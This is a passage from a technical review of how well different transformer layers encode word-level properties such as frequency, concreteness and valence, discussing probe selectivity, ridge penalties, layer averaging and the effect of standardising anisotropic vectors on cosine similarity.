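With raw R² instead of selectivity, the share for decoders is still low, at 0.52% (3 of 580 cases). In encoders it rises from 7.41% to 29.66% (172 cases), more than an even spread would give. The average drop from the best layer also halves, to .027. Avoiding the last layers is therefore good advice for these decoders by either measure, but for the encoders it depends on whether one subtracts the scores on shuffled ratings.

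### Why selectivity and raw R² disagree

Selectivity is R² on the true ratings minus R² on shuffled ones, so subtracting selectivity from R² in the first table gives the shuffled scores. They average −.14 at the first layer and −.08 at the last in encoders, and −.16 and −.13 in decoders. The shuffled score is lower at the first layer than at the last in all ten models, so subtracting it raises the first layer's result more.

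In DeBERTa, the last layer predicts the true ratings better than the first, with an R² of .55 against .50. But the R² on shuffled ratings is −.07 for the last layer and −.16 for the first, so subtracting it gives the first layer the higher selectivity, .66 against .62. Across the ten models, the last layer beats the first in nine by raw R², but by selectivity it wins in only four and ties in three.

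The reason a shuffled score can be so far below zero is that the probe makes confident guesses about noise. Its predictions ŷ for new words then have nothing to do with the shuffled ratings y, and the squared errors add up:

Σ (y − ŷ)² ≈ Σ (y − ȳ)² + Σ (ŷ − ȳ)²

Dividing by Σ (y − ȳ)² and subtracting from 1 gives

shuffled R² ≈ − Σ (ŷ − ȳ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

A score of −.16 thus means that the variance of the predictions was 16% of the variance of the ratings, although there was nothing to predict. In the most extreme case, −.58, it was 58%. A probe that always guessed the mean would score about 0. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the equivalent point about control tasks with labels. For a word that was not in the training data, the best possible control probe guesses the most common label, and a probe that does worse is overfitting.

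A large enough ridge penalty would prevent such negative scores by shrinking all the predictions towards the mean. *Designing for Prediction* (2026), a mathematical study of out-of-sample accuracy, shows that with the best ridge penalty, R² nearly equals the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes, which can't be negative. When an unpenalised regression overfits, the two can differ widely. Shuffled scores of −.16 therefore suggest that the penalty was too weak for shuffled ratings. Tikhomirova and Wulff allowed values up to 10,000, while Hussain and colleagues had allowed up to 100,000. With a higher limit, the shuffled scores should move towards zero and selectivity towards raw R².

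A probe's settings can affect selectivity more than the choice of layer does. Hewitt and Liang restricted the weight matrix of their linear part-of-speech probe and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy on the first ELMo layer fell by only 0.2 points, but selectivity rose by 7 points, from 26.0 to 33.0. That rise is larger than the difference in selectivity between the first and second layers.

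Some correction for overfitting is reasonable, but subtracting the whole shuffled score probably corrects too much. After shuffling, all the variance in the ratings acts as noise. Before shuffling, roughly half of it is signal that the probe can predict, so a probe with the same penalty has only about half as much noise to fit. Subtracting only half of the shuffled score would put DeBERTa's first and last layers level, at about .58. If that is the better correction, the two layers can't be safely ranked by either the uncorrected scores, which favour the first layer (.66 against .62), or the fully corrected ones, which favour the last (.55 against .50).

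Wide vectors may have a similar effect on comparisons between models, because they give a probe more ways to fit noise. Across all layers, the shuffled scores average −.15 in the decoders and −.11 in the encoders. The decoders' best layers score .73 in selectivity and the encoders' score .66, but the lead is smaller in raw R², at .58 to .54.

The shuffled scores don't always vary by layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probed small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones. The shuffled scores for that task stayed between .4980 and .5020, against a baseline of .5000, with no pattern across layers, so subtracting them could not have changed the ranking. In any study, a plot of the shuffled scores by layer would show readers whether they vary.

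### One penalty range for every layer

Because ridge regression is sensitive to scale, it also matters that Tikhomirova and Wulff used the same range of penalties for every layer. Consider a direction along which the word vectors have a variance of 1. With 3,200 training words and λ = 10,000, ridge regression keeps

3,200 / (3,200 + 10,000) ≈ 24%

of the unpenalised fit along that direction. If another layer held the same information in vectors ten times as long, the variance would be 100 and the share would be 320,000/330,000, or 97%. A probe could then score very differently on two layers that differ only in scale.

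Tikhomirova and Wulff don't mention standardising the coordinates, although they describe the vectors as "post-norm", which may mean that some normalisation had already evened out their lengths. The shuffled scores are indirect evidence against a large mismatch in scale. Longer vectors in the later layers would weaken the penalty there and make the probe fit more noise, but Mistral's shuffled score is fairly steady, at −.17 at the first layer, −.16 on average over all layers and −.14 at the last. Repeating the analysis with standardised vectors and a wider range of penalties would be a better test.

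### From frequency to valence

The most interesting claim in the study concerns the order in which properties peak. Tikhomirova and Wulff computed each property's centre of mass and found that properties of word use lie at shallower depths than properties to do with experience and emotion. For averaged vectors, the 17 categories run as follows, from shallowest to deepest:

1. Frequency
2. Variety of contexts
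3. Semantic neighbourhood (how close in meaning a word's neighbours are)
4. Age of acquisition
5. Visual lexical decision (recognising a written word)
6. Naming (reading a word aloud)
7. Auditory lexical decision (recognising a spoken word)
8. Familiarity
9. Concreteness
10. Social relevance
11. Iconicity (how much a word resembles what it means)
12. Motor experience
13. Arousal
14. Sensory experience
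15. Valence
16. Dominance
17. Semantic decision (judging whether a word is concrete or abstract)

The top and bottom of this list are fairly stable. Frequency ranks first under all three extraction methods and both measures, selectivity and raw R². Arousal, valence and dominance rank between 13th and 16th under both contextual methods on either measure. The middle of the list varies more. With isolated words, concreteness rises to 4th place and familiarity drops to 16th.

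Agreement between individual models is a harder test. The researchers ranked the 58 properties by depth in each model and computed Spearman's correlation for each of the 45 pairs of models. They write that every correlation for averaged vectors exceeds .30, but their figure shows two exceptions, DeBERTa with Mistral at .23 and DeBERTa with Qwen3 at .24. Within an architecture class, the correlations range from .58 to .99. The highest is between BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, which both started from the pretrained network XLM-RoBERTa, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence.

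The 16 measures of frequency and variety of contexts are nearly copies of one another, and most of them sit at the shallow end. That alone could make the models' rankings look similar. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore repeated the analysis without them and judged the correlations robust. They also repeated it with raw R². The full results for averaged vectors are less uniform:

| Measure | Properties | Pairs above .30 | Negative pairs |
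|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | all 58 | 43 | 0 |
| Selectivity | 42, without frequency and variety of contexts | 33 | 4 |
| Raw R² | all 58 | 25 | 17 |
| Raw R² | 42, without frequency and variety of contexts | 26 | 14 |

Frequency explains some of the agreement, and the use of selectivity explains more. Most of the pairs of models whose rankings correlate negatively include DeBERTa or GPT-OSS. By raw R² on all 58 properties, DeBERTa's ranking correlates negatively with those of all nine other models, down to −.65 with Phi-4. Among the other eight models, only three of the 28 pairs correlate negatively, and none is below −.20. So most of the models share a rough order, but it isn't a general property of transformers.

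The position of a single property within the order is even less certain. Valence, arousal and dominance each have two sets of norms, one from people who rated words on a nine-point scale and the other from people who chose the highest and lowest words in small groups. For averaged vectors, the two valence norms rank 46th and 51st in depth out of 58, the two arousal norms 42nd and 50th, and the two dominance norms 44th and 54th. The rating method can therefore move a property by up to ten places, which is more than the distance between valence and arousal.

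The rank of concreteness depends even more on how researchers measure it. Concreteness ratings rank 33rd, the time people take to decide whether a word is concrete or abstract ranks 39th, and their accuracy ranks last, at 58th. Hussain and colleagues found that semantic decision is among the harder categories to predict from any kind of word vector, and the centre of mass is less reliable when scores are low and the profile is flat. Correlations between norms make the order less certain still, and Tikhomirova and Wulff advise against treating the properties as separate modules.

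The depth at which a property becomes readable may also depend on how fine a distinction the probe has to make. *Distinguishing concreteness differences in LLM representations* (2026) tested contrasts of varying difficulty. Even shallow layers separated very abstract words from very concrete ones with high accuracy. Finer distinctions were harder, especially among abstract words. Across models, accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. A single centre of mass for concreteness combines the easy and hard contrasts, so part of the distance between two properties in the list may reflect how many fine distinctions their ratings contain.

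## Lower layers and averages in BERT-size encoders

Before researchers turned mainly to large decoders, most evidence about layers and word meaning came from BERT and similar encoders with 12 or 24 blocks, which are small by today's standards. Most of that work dates from 2019 and 2020. The results led to advice to build type-level vectors from the lower layers and to average several layers instead of picking one. The case for averaging is stronger. The advantage of lower layers depends on how many sentences are used to build each word's vector, and probably on whether words are compared by cosine.

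### Context builds up with depth

Attention adds information from the rest of the sentence in every block, so a word's vectors from two different sentences should start out nearly identical and become less similar in later layers. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured this in BERT-base, GPT-2 and ELMo using each word's self-similarity, the mean cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences.

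Raw cosines can mislead because even two random words have a cosine close to 1 in GPT-2's last layer. A cosine of .95 between two occurrences of "dog" could therefore mean that they are less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the mean cosine of random words at the same layer. The adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. It was among the lowest for words such as "the" and "of", which have few senses, so the variety of a word's contexts seems to affect its self-similarity more than its ambiguity does.

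To see what this implies for type-level meaning, split a hidden state into two parts:

h_ℓ(w, c) = t_ℓ(w) + d_ℓ(w, c)

Here t_ℓ(w) is the mean vector of word w over all its contexts, and d_ℓ(w, c) is the deviation in context c. If all the vectors have the same length, the raw self-similarity is about

‖t‖² / (‖t‖² + mean ‖d‖²)

When self-similarity falls, the sentence accounts for a growing share of the vector. But t may still represent the word just as well, and averaging over many sentences should remove most of d.

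Ethayarajh also reports that a single static vector explains, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states at every layer of all three models. This figure is hard to interpret because every occurrence of a word has the same vector in ELMo's input layer, so his formula should give 100% there. The reported values presumably measure only d, the variation around the word's mean. If so, they don't show that t is small or that a static vector would be a poor substitute.

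Later work mostly confirms the drift. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses another cosine-based measure of how strongly word identity shapes the vectors. The measure falls from .735 to .290 in GPT-2 and from .662 to .209 in BERT between the first and last of the 12 layers it lists. It also declines in two decoders with 12 and 13 billion parameters. But in ELECTRA, another 12-layer encoder, it drops to .250 halfway up and then climbs to .542. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how well a linear probe identifies the token fluctuates with depth and is lowest in the middle layers. Performance on semantic tests also stagnates or drops there, so a layer that loses word identity doesn't necessarily gain meaning.

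### Six languages and five tasks

The founding study on type-level meaning is the one by Vulić and colleagues, who expected to find it in the lower layers because the upper ones depend more on context. They used a separate 12-block BERT for each of six languages (English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish), as well as multilingual BERT. For the 100,000 most frequent words in each language, they took vectors from the word alone or averaged them over 10 or 100 sentences. They then tested the vectors on five tasks:

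- *Similarity*: do the cosines of word pairs follow human ratings?
- *Analogy*: given "a is to b as c is to what?", is the right word the one closest to c − a + b?
- *Word translation*: after fitting a linear map between two languages on 5,000 word pairs, how highly does the correct translation rank for 2,000 others?
- *Document retrieval*: can sums of word vectors match 60 queries to documents in another language?
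- *Relation prediction*: can a neural network tell from two vectors whether the words are synonyms, antonyms, part and whole, and so on?

The next table shows scores for single layers, with each word's vector averaged over 100 sentences. The metric differs by task, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English similarity | .503 | .513 (layer 1) | .459 | .390 |
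| Finnish similarity | .445 | .466 (layer 1) | .421 | .286 |
| English analogies | .220 | .293 (layers 2 and 4) | .240 | .229 |
| English–German translation | .310 | .400 (layer 3) | .373 | .287 |
| English–Finnish translation | .309 | .369 (layer 4) | .329 | .192 |
| German–Finnish translation | .211 | .303 (layer 5) | .291 | .236 |
| English–German retrieval | .059 | .060 (layers 1 and 3) | .036 | .038 |
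| English–Finnish retrieval | .038 | .040 (layer 1) | .006 | .007 |
| German–Finnish retrieval | .054 | .057 (layer 1) | .017 | .030 |

All scores peak between layers 1 and 5, but the gain over the embedding depends on the task. For similarity and retrieval, the best layer scores at most .021 higher than the embedding, so the transformer blocks add almost nothing before scores start to fall. For translation and analogies, the first few blocks add .06 to .09. The last layer is not always the worst, since English similarity is lowest in layer 9, at .361, and then recovers slightly.

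Sentence-specific content (d) can't easily explain the whole decline. Averaging over 100 independent sentences should cut the variance of d to about a hundredth, yet layer 12 still scores far below layer 3 on English–German translation. The content shared across sentences (t) may also suit these tests less well in the upper layers.

The study's design may also contribute, because when a word didn't occur in the sampled sentences, the team used the vector of the word encoded alone. These isolated vectors do especially badly in the upper layers. On English–German translation, layer 12 scores .104 with isolated vectors and .287 with vectors taken from sentences. Even a modest share of isolated vectors could therefore lower the upper layers' scores more than the lower layers'.

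The decline is also much smaller when a trained model is given the vectors as input. In relation prediction, the same layer-12 vectors that did so poorly in translation reached an F1 score of .683 for isolated English words, compared with .718 for the best average of layers and .473 for random vectors. The claim that type-level meaning sits in the lower layers therefore seems to depend partly on using cosines to compare vectors.

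### How much averaging adds

For words encoded alone, the average of layers 0 to 6 scored .561 on similarity, while the average of the upper layers scored .218. The gap was also wide for translation (.432 and .230) and retrieval (.076 and .008). The team describes the upper group as the top six layers, but the appendix lists seven, layers 6 to 12. The study's starkest contrast between lower and upper layers comes from these isolated words, on which the upper layers perform worst.

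The results for words in sentences give a fairer idea of what averaging adds. All the averages start at layer 0.

| Task | Best single layer | Best average | Last layer included |
|---|---|---|---|
| English similarity | .513 | .518 | 4 or lower |
| English–German translation | .400 | .542 | 12 |
| English–Finnish translation | .369 | .504 | 10 |
| German–Finnish translation | .303 | .402 | 10 |
| English–German retrieval | .060 | .106 | 12 |
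| English–Finnish retrieval | .040 | .107 | 4 |
| German–Finnish retrieval | .057 | .132 | 6 |

Averaging raises translation scores by about a third and retrieval scores by 77% to 168%. It adds .005 to the correlation on English similarity, which is too little to count as evidence. With 1,888 word pairs, the standard error of each correlation is about .02, although some of that error would cancel when two sets of vectors are compared on the same pairs.

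Vulić and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing how many layers to average, so they picked the best averages on the evaluation data. They picked the best single layers the same way, but from 13 candidates instead of six, so selection should favour the single layers, if anything. Selection also can't explain the gains from averaging in translation and retrieval, because every tested average that reaches layer 4 or beyond beats the best single layer in all six rows.

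The evidence for leaving out the upper layers is weaker. Vulić and colleagues write that averaging across all layers "generally hurts performance", but with 100 sentences per word the drop is small. Over ten language pairs, the translation score is .410 with layers 0 to 10 and .407 with all layers. The retrieval score is .110 with layers 0 to 6 and .106 with all layers. Using all layers lowers the English relation prediction score only from .721 to .715.

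English–German translation even improves with every extension of the average:

| Layers averaged | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–6 | 0–8 | 0–10 | 0–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | .390 | .430 | .461 | .472 | .461 | .446 |
| 100 sentences | .401 | .459 | .504 | .532 | .540 | .542 |

Adding the last four layers to the average lowers scores for isolated words but raises them slightly for words in sentences, even though each of those layers scores below .30 by itself. In multilingual BERT, with 10 sentences per word, average translation scores also keep rising as more layers are included, from .178 for layers 0 to 2 to .277 for all layers. A plain average of every layer is therefore a reasonable default for an encoder when the words come from sentences, though Vulić and colleagues name Finnish similarity as one task where including the upper layers hurts performance more. For isolated words,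 it is safer to stop around layer 8.

The best layer averages beat fastText's static vectors on relation prediction, analogies and three of the four similarity tests, but fastText still scores higher on average in translation (.448 to .410) and retrieval (.148 to .110).

### More sentences, later peaks

If sentence-specific content makes the upper layers worse at capturing word meaning, they should catch up as each word's vectors are averaged over more sentences. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) found some evidence of this in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*. They made static word vectors from BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT by averaging over Wikipedia sentences, then compared the cosines between these vectors with human ratings in four English datasets covering 2,005 words.

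With 100,000 sentences in total, or about 50 per word, BERT-base did best in layers 0 to 3, and its performance dropped sharply in later layers. With more sentences, the best layer tended to be higher. On SimLex-999, a set of rated word pairs, the best of BERT-large's 24 layers was layer 1 with 100,000 sentences, layer 6 with 500,000, and layer 15, in the upper half of the model, with a million. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the shift to the greater variance of the later layers, which averaging over more sentences reduces.

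But the SimLex-999 score rose only from .504 to .524 over the same range, and on another dataset, WS353, the peak stayed at layer 6 throughout. Many layers of BERT-large must score nearly the same, so a small change in the vectors can move the peak by many layers.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best layer for each dataset is unfair to Word2Vec and GloVe, the older static vectors in their comparison, so they also report scores for fixed layers. With 500,000 sentences, using layer 6 of BERT-large for every dataset lowers scores by at most .015 compared with the best layer for each, and it outperforms both older methods on all four datasets. Using layer 1 of BERT-base lowers scores by up to .030, and it scores just below Word2Vec on one dataset of verb pairs.

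Ethayarajh had earlier built static vectors from the first principal component of each word's hidden states. BERT's lower layers again did better on most benchmarks. On SimLex-999, for instance, layer 1 scored .315 and layer 12 scored .233. These numbers aren't comparable with those of Bommasani and colleagues, since GloVe scores .194 on SimLex-999 in his table and .371 in theirs. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings* (2021) adds the practical objection that the principal component requires storing every occurrence of a word; a mean needs only a running total.

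Some models peak before the first block. With 100,000 sentences, the best layer of RoBERTa-base was layer 0 on all four datasets. The embedding table is learned during training, so there is no reason to expect it to contain only arbitrary codes for words. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) clusters the entries of RoBERTa-base's table and finds a range of semantic information in them. A low peak may partly reflect the meaning already in the table. In *Cross-Domain Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Pretrained Language Models* (2025), a study of specialist vocabulary, layer 0 of the multilingual model XLM was not much worse than layer 1 for translating legal and financial terms, though the gap was larger for medical ones.

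### Compounds and idioms

Expressions such as "silver bullet" are a harder test, because their meaning isn't simply the sum of their words. *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models* (Miletić and Schulte im Walde, 2024) reviews the research and finds that many studies use the last layer, while most of those that compare layers get better results from lower ones. Layer 0 was best for detecting metaphor in 24 Slovene phrases. Layer 1 was the best single layer for judging paraphrases in more than 25,000 pairs of phrases and for predicting how far the meanings of 280 English compounds follow from their parts.

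The survey offers a plausible explanation for the results on compounds and metaphors. A probe or cosine similarity may detect a figurative expression by the mismatch between its words and their surroundings. In a low layer, the vector for "bullet" still mostly reflects ammunition, which clashes with a sentence about tax reform. In higher layers, the network has blended the sentence into the vector, so the clash is weaker. This doesn't explain the paraphrase result, where the task is to compare two phrases.

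The exceptions don't follow a simple rule. In one study of whether an idiom is meant literally, performance levelled off around layer 4 and generally peaked in the middle layers, while another study found higher layers better. When researchers compared phrases on their own, the best layers were early in RoBERTa, in the middle in BERT and late in DistilBERT, but when the phrases appeared in sentences, the middle layers were generally best in all the models. The survey also suggests that later layers may better represent idioms that a model has memorised.

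### When an average beats its best layer

Why should adding a bad layer to a good one ever help? Suppose two layers contain the same signal plus errors with variances a and b and covariance c. The error variance of their average is

(a + b + 2c) / 4

This is smaller than a, the error variance of the first layer alone, whenever b + 2c < 3a. If the two layers' errors are uncorrelated, c is zero, and adding the second layer helps even if its error variance is almost three times that of the first. If both layers make the same errors, differing only in size, adding the second layer helps only if its errors are smaller.

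In real networks the errors probably fall between these extremes. Vulić and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to measure how similarly vectors are arranged in different layers, and found that the similarity falls as layers get further apart. Distant layers are therefore more likely to make different errors, which would explain why weak upper layers can still improve an average.

Averaging over more sentences cancels errors that vary from one sentence to the next, but not errors that a layer repeats in every sentence. If layer 3 misrepresents "bank" every time, only averaging with other layers can reduce that error. For English–German translation, going from 10 to 100 sentences raises the score of the all-layer average only from .534 to .542, whereas going from the best single layer to the average of all layers adds .142.

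In English–Finnish retrieval, layers 0, 1 and 2 score .038, .040 and .022, but their average scores .081, which fits this account badly. Neighbouring layers should share most of their errors, so it is surprising that averaging three of them doubles the score. Chance could explain part of the gain, since there were only 60 queries, but averages of the first three layers also do better in the other two retrieval tests. Before relying on the retrieval gains, it would be worth checking that the averaged and single-layer vectors were processed identically.

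Averaging hurts when the extra layers are much worse or share the same fault, as the upper layers seem to for isolated words. It can also hurt when one layer is clearly the best for the task. Miletić and Schulte im Walde's survey gives the example of the 280 compounds, where pooling neighbouring layers lowered the scores. For token-level meaning, a plain average gives the lowest layers the same weight as the others, though they barely distinguish a word's senses. Loureiro and colleagues instead weight the layers by their scores, and they call their pooling method crucial for getting good sense vectors from newer models.

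### Larger models since 2025

Recent studies of larger models have mostly compared single layers, and none seems to have directly tested lower-layer averages for word meaning in a modern decoder. The closest work, *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025), didn't test averages, but it suggests that the advice to use lower layers may not carry over. It tested 32 decoders on judgements of which of two words is closer to a third. Agreement with people generally increased until the later layers, even though the words had no context.

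Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, applied several ideas from the BERT studies to eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They averaged each noun's vector over 50 sentences, left out layer 0 as too close to the word's form, and subtracted the mean vector before computing cosines. They analysed each layer separately and averaged over layers only for a benchmark, which used each word pair's mean cosine across all layers of the other models. For BERT, they used only the last layer and put each word in a fixed prompt, so their BERT baseline is probably weaker than it could be.

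*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), which probes word meaning in decoders modified to read context on both sides, also takes every word vector from the last layer. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) lists three methods for combining the layers of language models, but they produce vectors for whole texts. One could test combining layers for words with sentences and similarity ratings like those of Vulić and colleagues, using one set of words to choose the range of layers and another to score it. In most decoders, each layer's vectors would first need rescaling to a common length.

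## Why the last layer scores lower and what rescaling recovers

Last layers often do worse than the layers before them at predicting word ratings and similarity judgements. One explanation is that the last layer is specialised for making a prediction, such as the next word in a decoder. Another is that a few very large coordinates can dominate cosine similarity and hide the information in the rest. The score may also be lower because the last layer's vector is read after a final normalisation that the other layers haven't gone through. Rescaling helps to tell these explanations apart because it can't add information, so any improvement must come from information the vector already held.

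### From the current word to the next

In a decoder, a token's hidden state begins as that token's embedding and ends as the basis for predicting the next token. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) located this switch in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-block decoder. Gemma uses the same table of vectors to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the team could check which tokens a hidden state was closest to at any depth. In an article on the Fourier transform, the hidden state at "chord" matched "chord" up to layer 9 and the next word, "into", from layer 18. In between, it mostly matched the word "itself", which has no clear connection to either. Across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the switch came at around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed similar switches at other depths.

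The last layer's lower score seems to come from the training task. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture from the same initial weights to predict the next word, to fill in masked words as BERT does, or to translate. They sorted the hidden states of 1,000 common tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information the clusters carried about the token. In the next-word model, this information declined steadily with depth. In the masked-word model, it declined and then recovered in the top two layers, presumably because that model is trained to predict the word at the same position. The translation model lost much less of this information than the next-word model.

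Specialisation should therefore lower the last layer's score more in decoders than in encoders. Tikhomirova and Wulff's results fit this. The last layer's raw R² was .04 to .08 below the best layer's in their decoders, but only .01 to .02 below it in BERT and RoBERTa. This is weak evidence, because the decoders were also far larger. An encoder's last layer could still do badly on similarity tests, because restoring the exact word sharpens the difference between "sofa" and "couch".

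A prediction of the next word also contains much about the current one. Similar words tend to be followed by similar words, so the average last-layer vector for "lorry" should resemble the one for "van". That may be why decoders' scores drop so little at the last layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff's template offers a simple test of whether the last layer holds much besides the prediction, since the token after the word is always a question mark. If it holds little else, its scores should fall much further with the template than with real sentences.

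### How one coordinate swamps the cosine

Suppose word vectors have two coordinates that reflect meaning, with "car" at (2, 1), "lorry" at (2, 2) and "holiday" at (−1, 2). The table shows how the cosines change when we add a third, much larger coordinate unrelated to meaning.

| Third coordinate | car–lorry | car–holiday |
|---|---|---|
| None | .949 | .000 |
| 100 for all three words | .99995 | .9995 |
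| 100 for "car" and "holiday", 20 for "lorry" | .993 | .9995 |
| As in the row above, minus the mean | −.988 | .988 |
| As above, standardised | .297 | .167 |

The last two rows assume that, across the vocabulary, the first two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the third has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 40.

When the third coordinate is 100 for every word, all three words look nearly identical, but "lorry" is still closer to "car" than "holiday" is, so a rank correlation with human ratings wouldn't be lower. When the coordinate varies between words, the order reverses. Subtracting the mean doesn't help, because the coordinate still varies far more than the others. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which restores the order. The third coordinate still has a lot of influence here because there are only three,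 but it would have far less in a vector of 768.

Real models have such coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied the 12-block versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, a model that learns to predict words in shuffled order. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In GPT-2's last layer, two random tokens have an average cosine of .885, and three of the 768 coordinates account for 97% of it. This tendency of vectors to point the same way is called anisotropy. Subtracting the average cosine of random words, as Ethayarajh did, corrects for a constant shift but can't change which word pairs rank as more similar.

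The order does change in practice. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the single most influential coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones, compared with 99.9% at layer 0.

Cosines also depend on a token's position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens at the very start of a text had an average cosine above .99 with one another, compared with .623 for tokens elsewhere. GPT-2's tokenizer adds no start marker by default, so a word presented alone begins in that position, and raw cosines between isolated words are close to useless.

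Some of these large coordinates help the model predict common words. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layers of eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found between 4 and 38 coordinates that were extreme for most inputs. Pythia-12b had 36, and setting them all to zero cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%. Removing 36 random coordinates made almost no difference. When the team kept only the 36 extreme coordinates, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 inputs. Five of the eight models showed this pattern. Most of the extreme coordinates were not extreme in earlier layers.

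Specialisation and geometry are partly the same problem, since the coordinates that raise the probability of "the" in every context also distort the cosine between "car" and "holiday". Timkey and van Schijndel earlier found that the coordinates dominating the cosine in GPT-2 and XLNet barely affected predictions. But they removed one coordinate at a time from older and much smaller models, which may explain why their result differs.

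### What standardising recovers

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, tested several post-processing methods on the same four models. They averaged each word's vector over 50 to 200 Wikipedia sentences and compared cosines with human similarity ratings and analogies. The methods included standardising and all-but-the-top, which subtracts the mean vector and removes the roughly seven directions along which the vectors vary most. The table averages the eleven scores for each layer. The study's printed averages for BERT's post-processed vectors differ from the means of the individual scores by about .02, so the figures here are recomputed.

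| Model | Repair | Layer 0 | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | .495 | .579 (layer 8) | .530 |
| BERT | Standardising | .475 | .613 (layer 10) | .603 |
| BERT | All-but-the-top | .498 | .627 (layer 8) | .622 |
| XLNet | None | .564 | .629 (layer 4) | .458 |
| XLNet | Standardising | .559 | .651 (layer 12) | .651 |
| XLNet | All-but-the-top | .588 | .652 (layer 4) | .556 |

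Standardising moves XLNet's last layer from the lowest score of any layer to the highest. In BERT, it shrinks the last layer's deficit from .049 to about .01. Standardising is reversible and uses no human ratings, so the last layer must already have held the information that cosine similarity did not capture.

Rescaling lowers scores in some layers, slightly in BERT's first few and sharply in RoBERTa's last two. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that the coordinates in those two RoBERTa layers vary so little that dividing by their standard deviations amplifies noise. All-but-the-top recovers the loss in BERT's last layer but only about half of XLNet's loss. Using both methods together gave the best or nearly the best results in every layer.

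Timkey and van Schijndel reached a similar conclusion with 4,577 word pairs. After standardising, the later layers matched human judgements at least as well as the middle layers did. This weakens the case for taking type-level vectors from BERT's lower layers. Vulić and colleagues used raw cosines, so a few large coordinates may have caused part of the decline they found in the upper layers.

Better scores after reshaping the vectors are harder to interpret for sentences than for words. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius found that reshaping improved even random token vectors enough to almost match BERT's on sentence similarity. Sentences share words, so reshaping can help by changing how much each shared word counts. Two different words with random vectors have no such overlap, so the word-level gains are better evidence about meaning.

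### Why a trained probe needs the repair less

A linear probe can undo the effect of a large coordinate by giving it a small weight. If μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i, and z_i = (h_i − μ_i)/σ_i is its standardised value, then

Σ w_i h_i + b = Σ (w_i σ_i) z_i + (b + Σ w_i μ_i)

For every probe on the raw vector, there is a probe on the standardised vector that makes the same predictions, so without a penalty on the weights, standardising can't change the score. All-but-the-top discards directions, so it can only remove information that a probe might have used.

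Ridge regression breaks this equivalence because the effect of its penalty depends on each coordinate's scale. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated and, as in the earlier example, there are 3,200 training words and λ = 10,000. The penalty then shrinks the coefficient of a coordinate with XLNet's typical standard deviation of 0.77 to 16% of its unpenalised value, but a coordinate with a standard deviation of 20 keeps 99%. The probe can therefore fit noise in the large coordinate almost freely, while the penalty suppresses the useful ones. A smaller λ would shrink the useful coefficients less, and one lightly penalised coordinate among hundreds does little harm, so the problem is serious only when the researcher doesn't allow small enough values of λ.

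Training by gradient descent can also fall short of what is possible in theory. Sajjad and colleagues gave word vectors from each layer to a recurrent network and trained it on sentence tasks. These are the scores for the last layer on rating how similar two sentences are (a correlation) and on judging whether a sentence answers a question (accuracy):

| Model | Similarity, raw | Similarity, standardised | Questions, raw | Questions, standardised |
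|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .785 | .821 | .805 | .808 |
| RoBERTa | .643 | .827 | .732 | .814 |
| XLNet | .732 | .824 | .666 | .822 |
| GPT-2 | .274 | .802 | .638 | .796 |

GPT-2 evidently didn't learn to shrink its large coordinates, though it could have. After standardising, its last layer still trails its best layer by about .02 on both tasks, the widest gap of the four models. GPT-2 is the only one of the four that learns by predicting words strictly from left to right, so the remaining gap may come from the last layer specialising in that prediction, though it is small enough to be noise. Standardising affected sentiment scores much less, with BERT's last layer going from .878 to .883 and XLNet's from .892 to .886.

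The same team also trained a penalised linear classifier to recognise parts of speech from all of BERT's layers at once. The last layer supplied the fewest of the most useful coordinates when the vectors were raw, but it was among the top contributors when they were standardised. A ranking of layers by such a classifier's weights may therefore reflect little more than the scale of each layer's values.

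Geometry seems to explain only part of the gap in large decoders, because their last layers score lower even with linear probes. Specialisation is the most plausible reason for the rest, unless the range of ridge penalties turns out to cause the gap.

### Before or after the final normalisation

In recent decoders, the final normalisation is usually

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h)

where rms(h) is the root mean square of the vector's coordinates, g is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Cosine similarity ignores length, so dividing by rms(h) doesn't affect it, but g does. For an unpenalised linear probe it is the other way round, since the probe can absorb g into its own weights but not the division.

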